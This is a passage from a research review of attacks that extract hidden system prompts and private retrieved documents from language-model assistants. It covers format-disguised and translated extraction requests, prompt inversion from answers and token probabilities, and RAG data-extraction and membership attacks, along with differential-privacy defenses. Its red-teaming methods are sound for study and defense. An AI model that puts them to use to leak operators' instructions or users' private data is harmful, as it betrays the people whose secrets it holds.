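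A remark in the study's appendix supports this reading. Zheng and colleagues originally planted secrets such as passwords for online services in the prompts, but dropped them because they "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real prompts. An attack can therefore score well on similarity and still miss the exact facts an operator most wants to protect. For the online shop, a text saying that the assistant helps with orders, follows the refund policy and passes difficult claims to staff would probably resemble the hidden instructions closely without containing the refund limit or the discount code.

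### More attempts

Zheng and colleagues measured how similarity to a known prompt grew with the number of attempts on one model, Claude Sonnet 4. They compared JustAsk with three simpler attackers.

| Attacker | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Asking the model to reflect on itself | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Techniques chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
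| JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

Varying the requests helped a great deal more than repeating one kind, which gained almost nothing. JustAsk reached the same score in five attempts that random choice reached in ten. But with only three attempts, the plain request did better than either.

Each figure is the score of the best answer so far, which the researchers identified by comparing the answers with the true prompt. A real attacker doesn't have the true prompt and must choose an answer some other way, such as by checking which answers agree with each other. The best of ten answers will also usually beat the best of three, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier answers.

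Adapting to the model also had mixed results at this scale. In a test with three attempts on each of four models, the fixed requests from Wang and colleagues scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.941 on Gemini Flash, while JustAsk scored 0.752 and 0.812. They tied on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk was slightly ahead on GPT-4o, the model that best resisted the fixed requests. In a separate test on six models, the full JustAsk agent beat a version without its list of techniques on five of them, by up to 26%, but did 7% worse on Mistral Large.

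### Agents and the keyword measure

Li and colleagues studied longer, more structured prompts, such as those that tell an agent which tools it has and how to use them. Their attack begins with a blank template covering the model's role, input format, workflow, tools and output format. A second language model compares each answer with the template and writes the next question about what is missing. The attack stops when answers add nothing new, and starts again from a different angle if the target seems to be inventing details.

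They tested it on a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 prompts, the longest over 4,000 tokens, and on six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers. Agents normally show the user their actions but not their full written output, so the attacker put questions on a web page and relied on the agent to type its answers into a text box there.

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores give too much weight to common words and miss the parts that make a prompt work. In their example about reading a calendar, an instruction with the opposite meaning scores higher than a correct paraphrase. So they had a language model list the distinctive terms in each true prompt, such as tool names, roles and rules, and counted how many appeared in the extracted text. The table gives both measures for their attack on the six agents.

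| Agent | Similarity (out of 100) | Distinctive terms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 82.5 | 77% |
| Agent-S | 86.8 | 35% |
| AppAgent | 82.5 | 33% |
| BrowserUse | 86.2 | 27% |
| UFO | 79.3 | 17% |
| SeeAct | 78.0 | 4% |

MobileAgent and AppAgent have the same similarity score, but the attack recovered more than twice the share of terms from MobileAgent. SeeAct's score of 78 would pass JustAsk's threshold, although the attack recovered almost none of its distinctive terms. The researchers attribute this to SeeAct's very long tool descriptions, which contain far more terms than the attack could extract. On the chatbot, the attack recovered 31% of terms on average, compared with between 0.3% and 20% for five older attacks.

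Counting terms can also give credit for wrong or incomplete reconstructions. An instruction to refuse to read the calendar still contains the word "calendar", so a reversed rule can score as well as the real one. An attacker who learns that the shop's assistant has a refund limit, but not that it is $150, may get credit for the word "limit" alone.

How well confidentiality instructions seem to work depends on how leakage is measured. When Li and colleagues told the chatbot to ignore requests for its instructions, the average similarity of the extracted text to the original fell only from 81 to 73, about as little as in JustAsk's tests. But the share of terms their attack recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The chatbot still gave a similar general description of its instructions but leaked far fewer specifics. The choice of measure could also explain part of the gap between JustAsk's small reductions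 and the drop from 99% to 3% on GPT-4 reported by Wang and colleagues, who counted only replies that reproduced most of the wording.

Such results probably overstate how well the instructions work, because the attackers hadn't prepared for them. Li and colleagues note that none of the attacks they tested was designed to get around a defense. The SaTML teams were trying to get around defenses, and they beat every one.

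The researchers also tested how much an extracted prompt helps a later attack, in which they tried to make the chatbot print a set phrase against its instructions. The attack worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with text from their own extraction method. But text from an older method, which had recovered only 0.3% of the distinctive terms, still raised the rate to 41%. The researchers had also reworded the request when they added the extracted text, so some of the improvement may come from the new wording rather than the leaked text.

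### Requests for a file format

If a model refuses direct requests for its prompt, an attacker can disguise the request as a formatting task. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets such as keys and internal policies. They kept the 46 that no model revealed when asked directly. They then asked seven models to present their instructions in various codes and file formats, after checking that each model could produce the format requested.

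GPT-4.1-mini leaked 96% of the time when asked for YAML and 91% for TOML, two formats that programmers use for settings files. It leaked only 9% of the time for Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and 7% for Morse code. Across the seven models, the rate for TOML ranged from 53% to 91%. Sahu and colleagues suggest that models process a request for a settings file as ordinary formatting work rather than as a request for secrets. Adding one word about the format also often raised the rate.

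They then had another model rewrite the confidentiality sentence in each prompt as a short list of rules. In the printed example, the rules forbid revealing any part of the key or acknowledging that it exists, and state that they override every other request. They don't mention file formats, but the leak rate for TOML still fell from 91% to 41% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 63% to 7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LLaMA-3-8B it fell only from 87% to 61%.

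A language model judged the leaks and counted any paraphrase or fragment, so a high rate doesn't mean that the attacker recovered whole prompts. The rates for three of the seven models also match samples of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46. Neither problem affects the main finding, that an operator can infer little from a model's refusal of a direct request about how it will handle the same request in another form. Zhang and colleagues had used translation in a similar way on earlier models. They asked commercial chatbots to give their instructions in languages such as Finnish and Japanese, which an English-language filter may not catch, then translated the replies back.

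### Which rates can be compared

| Study | Models | Queries allowed | Measure of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro | GPT-3 | One request per attempt | Model prints the prompt | 3–24% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 | 105 (15 for GPT-4) | 90% of tokens, in order | 68–95% |
| Hui and colleagues | 50 applications on Poe | 4 | Exact text apart from punctuation | 68% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Best single request of 42 | More than 80% of the prompt, in order | 84–99%; 3–92% with an instruction |
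| Zheng and colleagues, unknown prompts | 41 | 20 attempts | Answers agree at 0.7 or more | 100% |
| Zheng and colleagues, supplied prompts | 4 | Not stated | Average similarity | 0.72; 0.59 with detailed warnings |
| Sahu and colleagues, TOML | 7 | One request | Any leak, judged by a model | 53–91%; 7–61% after rewriting |
| Li and colleagues, chatbot | GPT-4o | Adaptive, until answers add little | Distinctive terms recovered | 31% |
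| Li and colleagues, agents | 6 | Adaptive, until answers add little | Distinctive terms recovered | 4–77% |

The safest comparisons are within a row, between protected and unprotected versions of the same prompts. Comparing two attacks is also fair when one team runs both on the same targets. Hui and colleagues did this on Poe, where the handwritten requests from Zhang and colleagues recovered 20% of prompts exactly and the computer-written ones recovered 68%.

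That test also shows that success rates carry over poorly to new targets. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues recovered every sentence of the prompt in 43% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. When Hui and colleagues tried the same requests on Poe, the requests succeeded 24% of the time by a similar measure. Hui and colleagues couldn't see which models the applications used or whether anything filtered the replies.

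The results of Zhang and colleagues and the unprotected results of Wang and colleagues are the most comparable across studies, since both compare the extracted words with a known prompt. But their thresholds differ, and one rate allows a guess based on up to 105 replies while the other is for a single request. The 100% for JustAsk can't be compared with any other row, because it measures whether answers agree with one another. The table also can't show whether models have become better at keeping prompts secret since 2022, because the studies used different prompts, requests and measures as well as different models.

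## Reconstructing a prompt from ordinary answers, 2023–2026

Even when an assistant refuses every request for its instructions, those instructions still shape its other answers. *Prompt inversion* means working out a hidden prompt from a model's ordinary answers or its output probabilities. The questions look like any customer's, so a filter for requests to reveal the prompt won't detect them.

Most attackers would train a second model, called an *inverter*, to predict a prompt from the target model's output. They would create the training data by running a large collection of known prompts through the target model and recording the outputs. After this preparation, which is most of the work, the inverter can guess an unknown prompt from its output.

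### One list of probabilities

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, assigns a probability to each of 32,000 possible next tokens. Morris and colleagues gave their inverter only these probabilities, from a single step. They trained it on 2.33 million prompts of up to 64 tokens each.

The inverter exactly recovered 27% of new prompts from the same collection using the basic version of Llama 2 and 23% using the chat version. Many wrong guesses had the right form but the wrong details. For example, the inverter reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck, *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize as one about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer. The same kind of error in the online shop's prompt would produce a refund rule with the wrong limit. Exact recovery from the chat version fell to 8% on a separate set of programming requests and 7% on a set of conversations.

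This inverter needs nearly the whole list. When Morris and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, its guesses stayed poor until they had restored almost all the others. It therefore works poorly on a service that shows only the top five probabilities. But some services also let users raise any token's score, a feature called *logit bias*, which an attacker can use to rebuild the list.

Suppose the service always returns the most likely token, which is "yes" with probability 0.5, while "refund" has probability 0.005. Scores are log probabilities plus a constant, so the score of "refund" is lower by ln(0.5/0.005), or about 4.6. The attacker adds 4 to the score of "refund" and still gets "yes". Adding 6 produces "refund", as does adding 5, but adding 4.5 gives "yes" again. The gap is therefore between 4.5 and 5, and each further query halves that range.

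Once the attacker knows the gap gᵢ between every token i and the most likely one, the probabilities follow, because they must add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(−gᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−gⱼ).

The search takes one query per token for each bit of precision. At ten bits, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens requires 320,000 queries for a single list.

Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely token, so nobody can estimate the probabilities by repeating a question. But the search with logit bias works at temperature zero, so the service would have to remove that feature too. An attacker can also ask different questions, and the ten that revealed the shop's refund limit would work just as well at temperature zero.

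### Sixty-four ordinary answers

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) introduced output2prompt, which reconstructs a hidden prompt from the text of many answers to it, without using probabilities. To train it, they collected 64 answers from Llama 2 Chat to each of 30,000 prompts, using a high temperature so that the answers would differ, and kept up to 64 tokens of each answer. Output2prompt processes each answer separately, then draws on all of them as it writes the prompt, so the memory it needs is proportional to the number of answers. Training took four hours on one graphics processor.

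Output2prompt exactly recovered 21% of new prompts from the same collection, with an average embedding similarity of 96.7 out of 100. More answers improved the guesses, but they helped little beyond about 64 because further answers to the same prompt mostly repeat information from earlier ones. Going from 64 to 256 answers raised the BLEU score, which counts shared runs of words, from 56.8 to 57.7.

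Unfamiliar prompts were much harder to recover. On two other collections, almost none of the inverter's guesses were exact, although similarity stayed above 83. The inverter generalized better to other models than to other kinds of prompt. Trained only on Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 9% of prompts exactly from GPT-3.5.

In these tests the hidden prompt was the whole input, so every answer was a direct response to it. A system prompt affects answers less directly, because the model is also responding to the user's question. For system prompts, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used four ordinary requests to get a total of 64 short answers. The requests covered what the assistant is like, what users could ask it, when it would be useful and how it differs from ChatGPT.

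This inverter was trained on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real chatbots. On other prompts written the same way, similarity was 98.1 and BLEU was 36.8. On 29 prompts from real chatbots, similarity fell to 89.9 and BLEU to 6.4. The first scores were therefore higher in large part because GPT-3.5 had written both the training prompts and the test prompts.

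A test with prompts of different lengths shows how little the similarity score says about details.

| Average prompt length (tokens) | Average length of the guess | Similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 173 | 97.8 | 24.7 |
| 192 | 182 | 97.8 | 36.7 |
| 277 | 191 | 97.7 | 26.6 |
| 433 | 204 | 97.4 | 14.0 |

The inverter had learned to write about 200 tokens regardless of the prompt's length. A 204-token guess can't hold all the details of a 433-token prompt, yet the similarity score hardly changes. Such a summary might be enough for a rival shop, but it could easily leave out the refund limit.

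Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov acknowledge that their method may miss exact text. They also describe a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and then as a technology forecaster. Without the keyword, the answers reveal only the historian role. The shop's discount code is protected in the same way, since it has little effect on any answer until a customer enters it.

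### Probabilities over several steps

The probabilities for the first token of an answer may contain little information about parts of the prompt that affect only later tokens. Nazir and Finlayson therefore used the probabilities from many steps. The full lists would have been too large and too expensive to collect, so they first found a way to compress them without losing information.

At each step, the model's last internal state is a list h of D numbers. The model also has a fixed list of D weights, wᵢ, for each token i. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's score, wᵢ·h. The token's probability is

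pᵢ = e^(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ·h).

The sum on the bottom is the same for every token, so it cancels when the attacker compares token i with a reference token r:

ln pᵢ − ln p_r = (wᵢ − w_r)·h.

This equation is linear in the D unknown entries of h. D independent such equations determine h, which determines the probabilities of all the other tokens. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because the inverter can learn directly from the differences on the left side.

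For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of probabilities needed at each step from 100,277 to an estimated 4,600. An attacker can cover 21 steps with fewer probabilities than one full list contains. Nazir and Finlayson compared their method with the two earlier methods on Llama 2 Chat. The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly.

| What the inverter sees | Familiar kinds of prompt | Programming requests | Conversations |
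|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, one step | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Text of 64 answers | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Probabilities, 64 steps | 51% | 60% | 13% |

The later steps help because a model tends to repeat or paraphrase its prompt as it answers. In one example, the inverter could identify the word "afraid" in the prompt only after "fear" had appeared in the answer. Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, was harder to invert. With 32 steps, the method recovered 33% of the familiar prompts, 22% of the programming requests and 5% of the conversations.

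System prompts were again much harder to reconstruct. Nazir and Finlayson scored each guess by *token F1*, which combines the share of the guess's tokens that are in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that are in the guess. The method scored 89 out of 100 on familiar prompts but 34 on the system prompts of real chatbots. Further training on 50 examples raised the system-prompt score to 44.

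The method also depends on knowing the target model. An inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, using 16 steps, scored 84 on that model but 47 on the 13-billion-parameter version. On a model from another company, Mistral, it scored 38, while output2prompt scored 61. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service uses may therefore do better working from text than from probabilities. The service can also block this attack by removing logit bias, though this would inconvenience users who rely on it.

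### Fewer answers, more access

Later methods need fewer answers from the target model but have other requirements. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the target model to guess the prompt and trained only the part that converts answers into the model's internal representations. The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, which is realistic for services built on open models.

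With eight answers per system prompt, the new method recovered two of 500 prompts exactly (0.4%). Output2prompt recovered none. GPT-4o scored how closely the recovered prompts matched the originals in meaning, and gave the new method 94 out of 100 and output2prompt 79. On users' own prompts, which are usually shorter and simpler, the new method recovered 10% exactly from a single answer.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, also worked from one answer, but without the target model's weights. They trained an inverter that takes an answer's tokens in reverse order and continues the text to predict the prompt from its last token to its first. For training data, they had the target model generate text from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They then trained the inverter further on 400 real prompts and tested it on 100 others. The real prompts were only about 25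 to 30 tokens long, and the main target, Qwen3-0.6B, is a very small model.

They report an "exact" score of 64.8, compared with 25.4 for the best version of output2prompt. But this can't mean that the method recovered 64.8% of prompts whole. A prompt recovered whole has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 would be at least 64.8, and they report 63.6. The score may be a token-by-token measure instead. The new method recovers more of the wording on this test, but the 64.8 isn't comparable with the 51% in the table above. On answers from a larger Llama 2 model, the same score was 17.

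### Testing for a known prompt

Someone who already has a candidate prompt can test it instead of reconstructing one. For instance, the shop might suspect that a rival has copied its instructions. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a test that Levin and colleagues designed for this.

The tester asks the service a set of questions several times each, then puts the same questions to the same model running the candidate prompt. The tester converts every answer to an embedding, averages the embeddings for each of the two groups of answers and measures how similar the averages are. If both groups come from the same prompt, it makes no difference which group an answer belongs to, so the tester shuffles the answers to each question between the groups many times and recalculates the similarity each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the original,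 the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for changes in a model's political or religious slant. With short prompts written for the purpose, the test was right 95% to 100% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In an experiment with a real system prompt for Grok 4, it was right in all 50 comparisons.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that two prompts match, because the tester may have asked too few questions or the wrong ones. Two copies of the shop's prompt, one with a refund limit of $150 and one with a limit of $155, would lead to the same answers to almost every question. Only a question about a claim between those amounts would reveal the difference.

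If a reconstructed prompt produces different answers from the original, that doesn't prove much unless everything else is the same. *AgentProv* (2026) examined related tests, which check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. One test, which compares answers character by character, reported a change on three of five models when the only difference was a system prompt consisting of a single space. A scan of 75 model services found that 44% departed from the model's official format for conversations. A tester could therefore reject the right prompt because the service had formatted it differently.

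Probabilities make small changes easier to detect, for the same reason they help inverters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) studies whether the probabilities for one output token, after a short fixed question, can reveal changes to a service, including edits to its system prompt.

### The fewest answers any method needs

A better inverter might need fewer answers than these methods, but Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, sets a minimum for any inverter. Suppose a secret has K equally likely values, so the attacker starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty. After N answers, the attacker guesses the secret and is wrong with probability ε.

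Some uncertainty may remain after the guess. Imagine that somebody now tells the attacker whether the guess was right, which provides at most one bit. If it was right, there is nothing left to learn. If it was wrong, which happens with probability ε, at most log₂ K bits are left. The uncertainty remaining after the N answers is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K, and the answers must have supplied the rest, which is at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. If no answer can supply more than L bits, then

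N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / L.

For an adaptive attacker, L has to be the most information an answer could reveal at any stage of the attack. For example, the reply to a customer's first guess at the discount code reveals about 0.00002 bits on average, but once only two codes remain possible, a reply reveals a whole bit.

The shop's six-digit code holds 19.93 bits, so 20 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to find it. Now suppose each answer has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The most that such an answer can supply is

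1 − (0.25 log₂ 4 + 0.75 log₂ (4/3)) = 0.189 bits.

At that rate, an attacker needs about 106 answers to get all 19.93 bits. Fano's bound is lower because it allows for error and subtracts one bit. Under that bound, an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of being wrong needs at least 90 answers.

A simple attack needs far more answers than the minimum. The attacker could ask each of the 20 questions 23 times and take the majority answer, which finds the whole code about 91% of the time but uses 460 answers. This works only if the errors are independent, because repeating a question doesn't help if the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time.

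### A long prompt and a long answer

A whole prompt contains much more information than a code, and the amount depends on how predictable the text is to the attacker. If we assume three bits per token for an attacker who knows what such prompts usually look like, a 1,000-token prompt contains 3,000 bits. Recovering it exactly, with a 10% failure rate, takes at least 2,699 truthful yes-or-no answers, or about 14,300 if the answers are wrong a quarter of the time.

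But few assistants answer only yes or no. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 15 bits, so a 500-token answer can carry nearly 7,500. That is more than the whole prompt holds, so the minimum under Fano's bound is one answer. An assistant can reveal its prompt in one answer by reciting its instructions.

Answers to unrelated questions carry much less information about the prompt, because the question and chance determine most of the wording. But each answer may not need to carry much. At three bits per token, a 64-token prompt holds 192 bits, so 64 answers would need to supply only three bits each.

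Limiting the number of questions therefore guarantees little without a limit on how much information each answer can carry. If the shop's assistant could choose only among five fixed replies, each would carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An attacker would then need at least 1,293 answers to recover the 3,000-bit prompt, but the minimum for the discount code would be only 8. A cap of 100 questions per customer would protect the full prompt from one customer acting alone, but might not protect the code.

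### Showing probabilities or reasoning

Kaneko and Baldwin measured how the cost of an attack changes with what the user can see. They used GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models, and compared four levels of disclosure:

- the answer alone
- the answer and its token probabilities
- the answer and the model's written reasoning
- all three

The attacks on system prompts began with 20 handwritten requests. Two adaptive methods revised each request based on the model's responses, and a third only paraphrased it. An attack counted as successful if it recovered text with a ROUGE-L score of at least 80 out of 100 within the limit of 2,000 queries.

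The reported adaptive attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only answers, a hundred when it also saw probabilities, and a few dozen when it saw reasoning. These counts measure how many queries it takes to get a direct request to work, not how many it takes to invert ordinary answers. They also combine attacks on system prompts with attempts to obtain harmful answers and to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. According to the experiment's description, the system-prompt tests used only the five OLMo and Llama models.

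The direction of the effect is plausible for all three kinds of attack. Written reasoning may quote an instruction that the final answer leaves out, and probabilities show an attacker whether a revised request is getting closer to working even when the model still refuses. The size of the effect is less certain, because the study gives the reduction from showing both reasoning and probabilities as roughly tenfold in one place, and the reduction for harmful answers as between tenfold and a hundredfold in another.

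Kaneko and Baldwin also lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which made answers less random. By their measure, the answers then leaked less, and attacks needed more queries. Morris and colleagues likewise found that their inverter worked best at temperature 1 and worse at lower temperatures.

### A formula that fails on one question

Kaneko and Baldwin state Fano's bound for secrets with many possible values, but their headline result is a simpler formula. It puts the minimum number of queries at

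log₂(1/ε) / I,

where I is the number of bits that each query leaks. A secret with two equally likely values is enough to test it. Suppose the shop either is or isn't planning to close its Denver store, and the assistant truthfully answers a yes-or-no question about it. The answer supplies one bit, so I = 1, and the attacker knows the secret after one query with no chance of error. But for a failure rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives a minimum of 10 queries. For one in a million it gives 20, and as the permitted failure rate approaches zero, the supposed minimum grows without limit.

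The formula is therefore not a lower bound in general. The proof shows that the answers must supply at least the secret's entropy minus the remaining uncertainty. It then limits the remaining uncertainty to at most log₂(1/ε) and uses that limit as the amount the answers must supply, which doesn't follow.

For large secrets, the formula gives a valid but weak minimum because it ignores the size of the secret. At one bit per answer and a 10% failure rate, it gives a minimum of four queries for both the six-digit code and the 1,000-token prompt, while Fano's bound gives 17 for the code and 2,699 for the prompt. The logarithm of 1/ε belongs instead in calculating how many times to repeat a question with unreliable answers to become more confident of the result.

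Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak per query on logarithmic scales. For adaptive attacks, the fitted lines had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 on the seven models, so doubling the leak per query roughly halved the number of queries. For attacks that only paraphrased, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Kaneko and Baldwin write that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

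The leak on these plots estimates how much information the visible output gives about whether the attack succeeded, not how many bits it reveals about the prompt. The two can differ greatly, because a reply that recites a 3,000-bit prompt gives at most one bit about a yes-or-no outcome.

Part of the pattern could arise without any gradual leak of the secret. If one request in a thousand succeeds, an attacker needs about a thousand queries, and each outcome has an entropy of 0.011 bits. If one in a hundred succeeds, the attacker needs about a hundred, and the entropy is 0.081 bits. The number of queries falls tenfold while the entropy rises about sevenfold, which alone gives a slope near −1.2.

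The slope is best treated as a pattern observed in these attacks and models. It gives operators a reason to hide probabilities and reasoning, but they can't use it to calculate how many questions are safe to allow. That calculation requires an upper bound on how much each answer can reveal about the secret itself, which Kaneko and Baldwin did not measure.

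## Private documents and examples in context, 2023–2026

Differential privacy limits how much each answer from a database can reveal about any one person's record. Many assistants draw on something similar to a database, a collection of private documents such as the online shop's customer file. Researchers have measured how much these collections leak and have tried to protect them by adding noise.

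### How documents reach the context

A large collection doesn't fit in the context, so most systems select a few documents for each question, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system converts every document to an embedding in advance. When a question arrives, the system converts it to an embedding too, ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the question's, and copies the top few into the context. The model then answers the question using those documents.

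An attacker therefore has to make the system fetch the right document and make the model reveal it. According to *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), attackers steer the search with random text, passages written by another language model, or text optimized to resemble particular embeddings.

### Names and passages on request

Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, counted how often an unprotected system revealed patients' full names. They used invented medical records covering 100 fictitious diseases, and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The replies to 100 queries, each asking who had a particular disease, contained 81 to 90 full names, depending on the model.

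They also sent 1,000 ordinary questions from patients describing their symptoms. None of the questions asked for a name, but between 4 and 22 appeared. These are small models, so the rates may not carry over to current commercial systems, but the results show that a system can leak names without an attacker.

*Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) describes an attack that compares a retrieval-augmented system's answers with those of a standard model that has no access to the private documents. A large difference suggests that the information came from those documents. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on two collections, one medical and one of business communications. Each collection covered a narrow field, which made it easier to write queries that would retrieve private information.

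### Covering a whole collection

A rival may want the entire collection, but repeating one kind of query tends to fetch the same documents. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) therefore introduced an automated attack that steers its queries toward parts of the collection it has not yet reached. The attack needs only an open model and a home computer. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates which topics the collection covers and uses the estimate to choose the next query.

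*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) reports six attack runs of 2,500 queries each against systems that retrieve images as well as text. The first 500 queries in a run retrieved between 273 and 356 different items, while the last 500 added only 50 to 131. No run retrieved the whole collection. The attack gradually abandons areas that stop producing new items, leaving it fewer places to search.

This slowdown does more to prevent extraction of a whole collection than to protect the people in it. A limit of 500 queries would have stopped each run early, but only after the system had fetched hundreds of items.

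In some attacks, the attacker never asks for documents to be repeated. *SNAPRAG* (2026) describes one called Silent Leaks, in which the attacker's own model writes natural-sounding questions about one concept, then moves to related concepts. Like prompt inversion, this attack is hard to filter out, but it can take a large and unpredictable number of queries.

### Testing for one document

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular patient-doctor conversation was in a collection of about 200,000. They used the method from *Riddle Me This!*, asking the system 30 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had written about each candidate conversation. The more questions it answered correctly, the more likely the conversation was to be in the collection.

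They measured success by the *AUC*, the chance that a document from the collection scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The attack reached about 0.6 on an unprotected system using Mistral-7B. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.717 with Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of data.

Both the size and the meaning of these figures are open to doubt. The one example that Wu and colleagues print pairs a conversation about involuntary head movements with questions about abdominal pain. If this mismatch is more than a printing error, the attack was weaker than it should have been. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of private retrieval, raises the opposite concern, that the figures may overstate the attack's success. Wu and colleagues describe their outside documents as coming from a different distribution,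 so the test may partly have detected a difference in subject matter.

### Forty groups and a noisy vote

Documents can also serve as examples for *in-context learning*, in which an operator shows a model solved cases of a task and the model follows the pattern. Suppose the shop gives its assistant 400 past complaints, each marked with whether it went to a manager, and asks whether a new complaint should go to one.

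To protect the past complaints, the shop divides them into 40 groups of ten, with no complaint in more than one group. The model answers the question 40 times, seeing a different group each time. Suppose it answers "yes" 31 times and "no" 9 times. The shop adds separate Laplace noise to each count and releases only the answer with the higher noisy count.

Changing one complaint affects only one group, so it can move at most one vote from one side to the other. That changes each of the two counts by 1, so noise of scale 4 gives ε = 2/4 = 0.5. The noise reverses the result only if it overcomes the lead of 22 votes. For a lead of d votes and noise of scale b, the probability of this is

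(1/2 + d/(4b)) × e^(−d/b).

With d = 22 and b = 4, the result is 0.0077, so the noise reverses this vote about 0.8% of the time. It would reverse a vote of 21 to 19 about 38% of the time. That uncertainty protects the complaints, since changing a single one could have turned the closer vote into a tie.

One answer therefore causes little privacy loss, but 200 answers have a total ε of 100 under basic composition. The advanced rule gives 102 for a δ of one in a million, so it doesn't help here. A tighter formula by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, which Zhang uses in the survey, gives about 62, still far too high for a useful guarantee. To keep the basic total at 1, the shop would need noise of scale 400 on every count, which would reverse even the 31 to 9 vote about 49% of the time.

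### Keeping the model's confidence

A vote discards information, because a group that favors "yes" by 51% to 49% counts as much as one that favors it by 99% to 1%. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, use the probabilities instead. The model sees one example at a time and gives a log probability for each possible answer. The method limits each of these to a range from −γ to 0, so that no example can have too much influence, and adds them up. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

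e^(ε × total / (2γ)).

In the paper's illustration, one example gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Voting counts this as 2 to 0 for the first answer. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.42 against 0.12 and preserves the uncertainty. As printed, the paper's clipping rule sets any log probability below −γ to zero, which would give the least likely answers the best score. The rule is presumably meant to set them to −γ, which is consistent with the range the paper gives elsewhere.

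The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three classification tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. The protected methods use ε = 4 per answer.

| Method | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.4 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| 8 examples, noisy vote | 65.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| 8 examples, Private PoEtry | 86.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| 25 examples, noisy vote | 85.3 | 85.7 | 76.7 |
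| 25 examples, Private PoEtry | 87.0 | 88.0 | 78.8 |
| 25 examples, no protection | 87.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

With eight examples, noisy voting did worse on two tasks than giving the model no examples. Private PoEtry came within a few points of the unprotected system, but it lost more accuracy under a stricter privacy budget. At ε = 1, in a task that required matching pictures to invented names, it was right 35% of the time with 4 examples, 54% with 8 and 79% with 20. The unprotected system scored about 89%, and guessing would score 20%.

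Romijnders and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell if an example was in the context. On four datasets, the attack's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.94 without protection and between 0.50 and 0.54 with a privacy budget of ε = 1. Each budget covers only one answer.

### Longer answers, one token at a time

A written answer contains many tokens, and a private vote on each would soon exhaust the privacy budget. In 2024 Tatsuki Koga and colleagues designed a system that uses the budget only for tokens that depend on the documents. Wu and colleagues use a version of it.

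The system divides the retrieved documents at random into groups. At each step, the model proposes a token without seeing any documents, then proposes one using each group. If a noisy count shows that enough groups agree with the first proposal, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it picks a token at random, strongly favoring those proposed by the most groups, and deducts a fixed amount from the privacy budget. That amount also covers the noisy checks since the last deduction.

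In a reply about a rash, for example, the model would produce most of the words without the documents, so most of the budget goes toward terms such as the name of a drug. If an answer has a budget of 10 and each deduction is 1, the system can take up to ten tokens from the documents. After the tenth it stops, even mid-sentence.

### One budget for many questions

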